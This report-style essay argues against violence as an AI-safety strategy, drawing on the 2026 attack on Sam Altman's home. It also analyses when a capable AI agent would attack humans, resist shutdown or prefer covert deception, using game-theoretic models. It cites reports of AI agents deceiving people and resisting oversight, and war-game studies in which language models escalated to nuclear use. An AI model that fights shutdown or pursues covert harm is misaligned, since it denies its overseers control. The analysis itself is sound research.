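The published debate is also one-sided for reasons unrelated to who is right, so the lack of published defences of terrorism is weak evidence that no good defence exists. One reader complained that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to correct the essay's mistakes, and the essay's author agreed. The author had asked two AI systems to look for errors, but had declined to set out the best case for violence for fear of being quoted out of context. Planning violence is also a crime, as a participant in the 2023 discussion noted, so people who favour it have good reason to keep quiet.

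### The attack of April 2026

On 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Later that morning, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Court documents show that he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

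He faces federal charges of attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Courthouse News reports that he also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*).

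He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge scheduled the state preliminary hearing for 19 August. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. So as of 8 July the allegations were unproven, and the law presumed him innocent.

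Whether the attack was terrorism depends on its purpose. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, though neither federal charge requires proof of that purpose.

The two sides also disagree about the defendant's state of mind. His lawyer told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it at that time. San Francisco's district attorney had earlier said there was no evidence of mental illness, and described a man who "understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News. The defence lawyer also called the case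 "a property crime at best" because nobody was injured, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

If the defence is right, we can learn little from the attack about where a fear of extinction normally leads. The prosecutors' account, if correct, would show that the fear can contribute to violence, but the defendant is one of a great many people who share it.

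Authorities say the defendant wrote that he was advocating crimes by others, and so had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message" (Associated Press, 2026). This reasoning is close to the taunt's, since both treat violence as proof of sincerity. An attack may well convince people that the attacker means what he says, but it gives them no reason to share his beliefs about AI, because sincere people are often wrong. Some will conclude that he is dangerous or ill.

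### Could a delay be enough?

After the attack, Yudkowsky argued that violence by individuals could not prevent extinction. In his view, no single person or company is essential to AI development, because others would carry on the work, and a ban would have to apply in every country to succeed. He argued that stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of humanity. The delay would be less than 5 percent because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

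One objection is that a delay might be enough, because safety researchers could use the extra months to solve more problems and diplomats could use them to negotiate. A reader of Yudkowsky's correctly pointed out that an act which achieves less than peaceful alternatives is different from an act which achieves nothing. Yudkowsky's claim that violence would achieve nothing is stronger than the case against violence needs, but it fits his view that anything short of a worldwide halt ends in extinction. Someone who thinks the risk falls gradually as safety research progresses would value each month of delay more.

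But the value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. Suppose an attack delays dangerous AI by three months, and each month of delay lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.3 points in total. Suppose also that lawful campaigning has a 10 percent chance of producing a treaty that would lower the risk by 30 points, and that the attack reduces this chance to 8 percent. The lower chance of a treaty adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points of risk, so the attack raises the risk by 0.3 points overall.

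With these numbers, the delay would have to last more than six months to make up for the damage to the treaty. If frightened companies also worked faster, there might be no delay at all. Someone who thinks a treaty is hopeless would reach a different result, because they would see less for violence to spoil. Higher stakes could not settle that disagreement, which is about the treaty's chances.

Another reader objected that small, independent groups often have advantages over powerful states. Those advantages may help them survive, but rebels who used terrorism fought longer than other rebels without winning more often, and a group that wanted to prevent extinction would gain nothing just by lasting longer.

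### Could a separate faction take the blame?

Violence might damage the wider movement less if it came from a group everyone could recognise as separate. A critic of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gave the example of radical environmentalists, who are clearly distinct from mainstream climate campaigners and don't seem to have affected them much. Experiments on radical flanks even suggest that a violent group can make moderates look more reasonable.

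Another campaigner against AI risk drew the opposite lesson from environmentalism after the April attack. A few environmental activists committed arson and other sabotage, some of which injured people. That was enough to bring the word "ecoterrorism" into common use and to make environmentalists in general seem more extreme than they were.

The essay's prediction that a single violent act would probably brand a whole movement permanently looks too strong, because environmentalism survived and kept its influence. But a faction can't control how clearly outsiders distinguish it from the rest of its movement.

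The April attack was a small test of this. The Associated Press reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned it within hours, and that PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, said the suspect had no role in the group. Critics still blamed people who warn about extinction. The damage may turn out to be modest, but one man acting alone made peaceful organisations spend time distancing themselves from him.

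### Distrusting an argument for harm

Some people who agreed with Yudkowsky about the consequences were still uneasy. They said that if the only objection to terrorism is that it doesn't work, then terrorism would seem acceptable whenever it did work. Yudkowsky denies that this follows from his view. In 2008 he argued that people should distrust their reasoning when it tells them to do harm for the greater good.

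His explanation was evolutionary. Ancestors who sincerely believed that they should take power for the good of the tribe may have left more descendants, whether or not the tribe benefited. If so, people have inherited a tendency to find such beliefs convincing, and someone who held one mistakenly would feel just as sure as someone who was right. A firm rule against certain acts protects people from mistakes they can't detect by thinking harder.

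The argument doesn't depend on the evolutionary story. Suppose someone calculates that a violent act has a 90 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 point. Before relying on that figure, they should ask how often people who reached this kind of conclusion turned out to be right, because the figure came from the same kind of reasoning. If those people were right one time in five, and the act raises the risk by 1 point the other four times, it raises the risk by 0.6 points on average.

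Self-doubt could also become an excuse for doing nothing, since people have selfish reasons to avoid danger as well as to seek power. But someone who gives up on violence can still campaign, do research or go to court. Mistakes in that kind of work are usually easier to correct than a killing.

### The most mistaken person acts

The danger grows when many people each decide separately whether to act. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take an action alone and the others can't undo it. Even if nearly everyone correctly judges that the action would do harm, one person who misjudges it badly enough will still take it.

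Suppose twenty people independently consider a harmful act, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

or 64 percent. With a thousand people, each of whom has only a 0.1 percent chance of making the mistake, it is still 63 percent. The person who acts will be the one who most overestimates the benefits, so the quality of the group's average judgement makes no difference.

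Being the only one in favour is therefore a warning sign. Suppose each of the twenty had a 50 percent chance of recognising a helpful act. Exactly one of them would then be about 20,000 times more likely to be in favour if the act is harmful than if it is helpful. In practice the evidence would be much weaker, because members of a movement read the same arguments and tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, someone whose allies almost all reject violence has more reason to suspect their own judgement than to assume that the others lack courage.

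The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI companies. If several companies can each build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first. Yudkowsky similarly complains that people who could be talked out of their optimism don't end up running AI companies. Anyone who fears AI for this reason should also be slow to trust their own judgement when deciding alone whether to use violence.

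### Why a general rule is worth keeping

People who oppose slowing AI down can also appeal to high stakes. One of Yudkowsky's readers wrote that everyone now alive will be dead within about a century without AI, but perhaps not with it. About 60 million people die each year, so someone who expected AI to end most of those deaths could count each year of delay as tens of millions of lives lost. By the taunt's reasoning, that person should be attacking those campaigning for a slowdown.

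Both sides can be sincere about AI even though at most one of them is right. A rule that permitted violence whenever people thought the stakes were high enough would permit both sides to use it, along with many people who hold stranger beliefs. Each side would then have to spend its resources on protection and retaliation.

Yudkowsky wants an international treaty against building AI more intelligent than people, and he thinks governments should be willing to enforce it with military force if diplomacy fails. He distinguishes this from violence by individuals because lawful force is meant to be predictable and avoidable. People can stay safe by learning what the law forbids and not doing it, but they have no way to know what every frightened stranger might decide to punish.

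Several readers objected that governments can be arbitrary too, and that the law may refuse to act. One cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I, in which the established ruler broke the rules. Such cases show that a government can stop being the predictable side. They lend little support to a lone attacker, because Parliament had public rules and an institution to enforce them, while nobody can know what would satisfy an individual acting on a private estimate of the danger.

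Even an unconstrained optimiser has a reason to want a reputation for keeping the rule against terrorism, because it needs others to negotiate with it. If it would drop the rule whenever the stakes seemed high enough, others would have the least reason to trust its promise to stay peaceful in its most important negotiations.

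## Whether a highly capable artificial agent would choose it

So far this report has used the idea of an unconstrained optimiser to set morality aside. An artificial agent could come fairly close to being one, because nothing guarantees that it would have scruples or care about status, revenge or belonging. It might also plan far better than any militant group.

Terrorism uses fear to try to make somebody else act. An agent strong enough to take what it wants doesn't need to frighten a government into handing it over, and a weak agent would risk being switched off by the people it depends on. Terrorism could appeal to an agent of intermediate strength if it can survive a government's response but still needs the government's cooperation.

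### Why different goals can lead to the same means

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same intermediate goals are useful for many different final goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to cure cancer could both use more computers, and neither can finish if someone turns it off.

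Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals. It could give machines with harmless goals a motive for conflict, because people may want to keep resources from a machine or shut it down, though violence isn't itself one of these intermediate goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on those states:

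U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At each step the agent assigns its resources to regions and acts in them. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. Of the plans its resources allow, the agent picks the one whose final state has the highest total utility.

An agent might not care what happens in some region, which might be the one where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in such a region that needs some resources at first but eventually returns them, like building solar panels that generate at least as much energy as was used to make them. They prove that if a cheap lunch yields resources that let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan interferes with the region.

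An agent that cares a little about the region will still take its resources if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose by changing the region. Suppose the agent can achieve 100 units of value elsewhere without the resources and 130 with them, and could lose at most 20 by changing the region. It will take the resources, because the 30 it gains is more than the most it could lose.

In one example, an agent in a universe made of bits wants as many bits as possible set to 1, and gives the bits in some regions more weight than others. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit to change a 0 into a 1. The agent interferes with a region whether or not it gives the bits there any weight. If it gives them none, it destroys all or all but one of them, as long as there are enough zeros to change elsewhere. If it does give them weight, it sets bits to 1 and destroys the rest for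 energy.

The agent in this model will trade with people only while trade brings in more resources than taking them by force or other means. Its decision therefore depends heavily on the balance of power, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may well be the better choice for a machine that isn't much stronger than humanity as a whole.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result is about taking resources, but terrorism takes none directly. The result also doesn't cover an attack that brings on a crackdown, since the agent may permanently lose resources it already had. Their model assumes that the agent can predict the results of its actions, including how other agents will respond. They acknowledge that it isn't suited to agents with limited knowledge and computing power, which are the kind people could build.

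### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue. He thinks that arguments for instrumental convergence often move from the first claim to the second without justifying the step. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Whether something is rational to pursue depends on the resources required, the risks and the alternatives, and so does the budget condition.

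Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, so we treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Given two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Given three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance and actions that allow more choices later, and in many decisions it is more likely to keep its current desires than to change them. Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources or staying alive.

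If anything, these biases count against terrorism, because the result of an attack depends heavily on how frightened and angry people react, and an attack can permanently rule out negotiation. But the biases are weak. Gallow also proves that an agent with random desires and three options has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing any given one, including terrorism. The random desires cover everything about how events unfold, though, so some of these agents would attack simply because they like the history in which they do, not as a means to a further goal.

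In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin objects that an action promotes a goal only by comparison with some other action. He argues that this is true on the best version of the usual account, on which promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it. For example, almost anyone has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but that shouldn't make us afraid of our neighbours, who rarely face that choice.

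Likewise, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire enormous resources rather than none. But Sharadin denies that almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire enormous resources rather than moderate ones, which is the claim that would imply danger. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that a strict maximiser might use the other $999,999 to guard against the small chance that the shop is shut. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would never have enough resources. So the objection works best for agents that have modest goals and are satisfied once they are "likely enough" to succeed.

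### When an artificial agent would fight

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Whether such a system attacks depends on how the value of cooperating compares with the values of a successful and a failed attack. Write these as C, S and F, and let p be the chance of success. Attacking is better only if

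p·S + (1 − p)·F > C.

If successful aggression is worth 100 to the agent, failed aggression 0 and cooperation 60, the agent needs more than a 60 percent chance of winning for aggression to be the better choice. If people can satisfy it easily, so that cooperation is worth 99, it needs more than a 99 percent chance. Shulman therefore suggests building systems whose demands are easy to meet, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between cooperation and successful aggression. A weaker system is less dangerous because it is less likely to win and has less reason to try.

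The threat of being shut down lowers C. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that a far-sighted agent facing even a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step can have a strong incentive to remove that threat. As a simplified example, suppose each step of operation is worth 1 to the agent, and it values each step 1 percent less than the one before. Its future is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 if there is no risk of shutdown, but only about 50 if there is a 1 percent risk at every step. If a failed confrontation would leave it with nothing, the agent does better by fighting when its chance of permanently ending the threat is above about 50 percent.

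Terrorism would rarely end the threat of shutdown, because it would leave people alive, frightened and still able to shut the agent down. If an attack raised the risk of shutdown from 1 to 10 percent per step, the value of the agent's future would fall from about 50 to about 9.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein treat the problem as a two-player game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an attack by AIs is anything that might stop humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative.

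| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

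In Salib and Goldstein's model, "attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently. They explain that anything less invites a devastating counterattack, and that an AI that killed only one chief executive would face reprisals from a much broader group of people. So even where violence is the better choice in their model, it isn't the limited kind that leaves a government in place to make concessions.

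### Can rights and trade prevent the fight?

Punishment can't deter an AI that already expects people to delete it. Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make the AI work almost entirely for them, but they would treat it less badly. In Salib and Goldstein's example, obeying is then worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans, so the AI prefers it to a mutual fight, which is worth 1,000 to it.

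That arrangement is fragile because it has to leave the AI with more than 1,000 and humans with more than 3,000, or one side will do something else. This is easy with 5,000 to divide, but if attacking is a little more destructive, so that only 3,999 remains, no division can satisfy both sides. Humans would also be giving something up for as long as they respected the right, so an AI would have reason to doubt that they would continue to respect it.

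Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time to use for its own goals. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get by attacking. Courts can enforce a contract for vaccines, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left to hear the case if the AI broke it.

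The model leaves out the uncertainty of gains in the distant future. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 3 and there is a 1 percent chance after each one that trading ends for good, the average total is only 3 / 0.01 = 300, however long the two sides hope to continue. Trade would beat attacking only if that chance were below 0.06 percent, or if each exchange were worth more than 50. The second condition may not be hard to meet, because a very capable agent could have extremely valuable things to sell.

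Mutual attack remains possible even with trade, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the other will be peaceful. If trade is worth 10,000, each needs to be only about 17 percent sure. Enforceable rights could therefore make peace much easier without guaranteeing it, but they would also give an AI property that it could later use in a fight.

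It is also unclear how long people would have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can benefit both sides even when AIs are better at every task, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on the tasks where its advantage is smallest. That is a good reason for an AI to hire people, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares would point out that it is a weaker reason to leave people their land and energy if those are worth more to the AI than their work.

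### What capability does to the budget condition

In the first worked example of the budget condition, an attack had to raise the chance of repealing a law by 11 percentage points.

An agent with the same budget that is three times as good at lawful persuasion gains 6 points from ten units instead of 2, so λ, the value of one unit, rises from 2 to 6. The other 90 units are then worth 540. If an attack carries a 50 percent chance of putting the agent out of action, it loses the agent 270 on average, plus the 60 that the ten units could have gained lawfully. To make up for this total of 330, the attack has to add 33 points.

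If an agent became three times as good at advancing its goal through both lawful work and violence, its choice between them would not change. Greater capability favors lawful work only if it helps lawful work more than it helps violence, and it probably does. An agent that invents useful things can sell them, and one that argues well can win over legislators. Greater skill at violence mostly means more damage, which does nothing to convince a government that the attacks will stop.

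A highly capable attacker would be especially hard to trust. A government that gave in to an AI that was improving every month would have to expect the next demand to come from a stronger opponent, whereas it can hope that a militant group will stay small. Salib and Goldstein describe a related danger, the "Thucydides Trap", in which the side that is stronger now has a reason to strike before its rival catches up. An AI that attacked civilians would prove to people that they were in this position while they could still act on it.

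Artificial agents may also have more to lose from discovery. When police arrest one cell of a militant group, the others can carry on. But if a company learns that one copy of its model has killed people, it can withdraw every copy, including those that were quietly gaining money or influence. The potential loss, W, then includes the prospects of all the copies.

An agent whose abilities are growing has another reason to wait. If, for example, it has a 10 percent chance of surviving an all-out human response today but would have a 60 percent chance in three years, an attack now would provoke that response while its chance of survival is still low, in return for a concession it might soon be able to get by trade or take for itself.

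### Where the argument fails

An agent that nobody can find or stop has little to fear from retaliation. If the risk of being put out of action falls from 50 to 5 percent, the capable agent in the example needs an attack to add only 8.7 points instead of 33.

Systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which Salib and Goldstein call "high-power", could be terribly dangerous, but they wouldn't need terrorism because they could impose what they wanted. Terrorism is more of a worry with an agent that has spread too widely for anyone to remove but needs people to run factories, pass laws or hand something over. It could keep up a threat for years and would still want concessions.

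An artificial agent might even be able to solve the assurance problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of two countries fighting over a holy site that they can't divide. They could draw lots, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to. An artificial agent might be able to bind itself, perhaps by letting inspectors verify how it would act. Its threats would work better, because a government could believe that compliance would end the harm. But its peaceful offers would also be more believable, so it isn't obvious that violence would gain more.

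An agent with no lawful options is a more immediate concern, because current law puts AI systems close to that position. They can't own property or enforce a contract, and their owners may delete them or take whatever they earn. An AI whose goal differs from its owner's may therefore have no lawful way to spend resources on that goal, and if it expects to be deleted tomorrow, it has no reason to save them. In that case λ and W are both zero, and any act that raises its chance of success even slightly is worth taking.

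A machine facing deletion could still argue its case or offer something useful in exchange for more time, and killing people would probably get it deleted sooner. The case against terrorism then depends entirely on backlash, not on the value of other options. That is a good reason to give such agents something to lose, whether or not contract rights are the best way to do it.

The third exception is an agent that wants destruction for its own sake. It needs no concession and doesn't care whether anyone trusts it. Its violence would not be terrorism if it weren't meant to influence an audience, but it would be just as deadly. The agent would still have reason to avoid small attacks while people could stop it, because those attacks would warn them, so an early absence of violence would not be reassuring.

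### Avoiding terrorism isn't the same as being safe

Most of the reasons against terrorism apply to any act that attracts notice, so they are weaker against covert harm. In the first worked example, a fraud that used as much of the budget as the attack but carried only a 2 percent risk would have to add about 2.4 points, compared with 11 for the attack. An agent with no scruples would prefer the fraud in a wide range of cases, and might do great harm through deception, theft or the gradual capture of institutions without frightening anyone.

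Terrorism has to be public to work, so people can respond to it. They have less chance to respond to harm done quietly. AI agents have already deceived people and resisted oversight, in tests and in ordinary use, and this behavior looks much more like quiet harm than like terrorism.

Peaceful behaviour is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of being hostile, and a weak hostile agent has a 95 percent chance of behaving peacefully. If a harmless agent always behaves peacefully, a peaceful record lowers the chance of hostility only to about 19 percent.

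### What language models do in crisis games

Researchers have tested how language models choose between diplomacy and force, mostly by having them play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations with five models. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, with options that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some simulations started with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict.

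All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from a peaceful start. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so this training probably matters a great deal.

It is hard to judge how aggressive language models are in a war game unless people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected the two groups differently.

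Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never gave in or withdrew. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline, much as a losing agent may gamble when it will have no later chance.

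These results make it hard to assume that a capable model will find the peaceful option by itself, but they are weak evidence about terrorism. The models were playing states with armies and nuclear arsenals, for which force is a normal policy tool, and no real person could die. The models may have been imitating the war stories and strategy books in their training data. Payne's 21 games are also a small sample, and companies have since released more capable models.

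The games also leave out most of what an agent would have to compare under the budget condition. A model playing a president doesn't have to choose between an attack and a court case that would use the same money, and nobody can switch it off for killing civilians. Salib and Goldstein cite a different kind of test, in which several AI systems sought power in text-based adventure games. That is closer to a test of instrumental convergence, but it doesn't show that a model would attack civilians to gain power.
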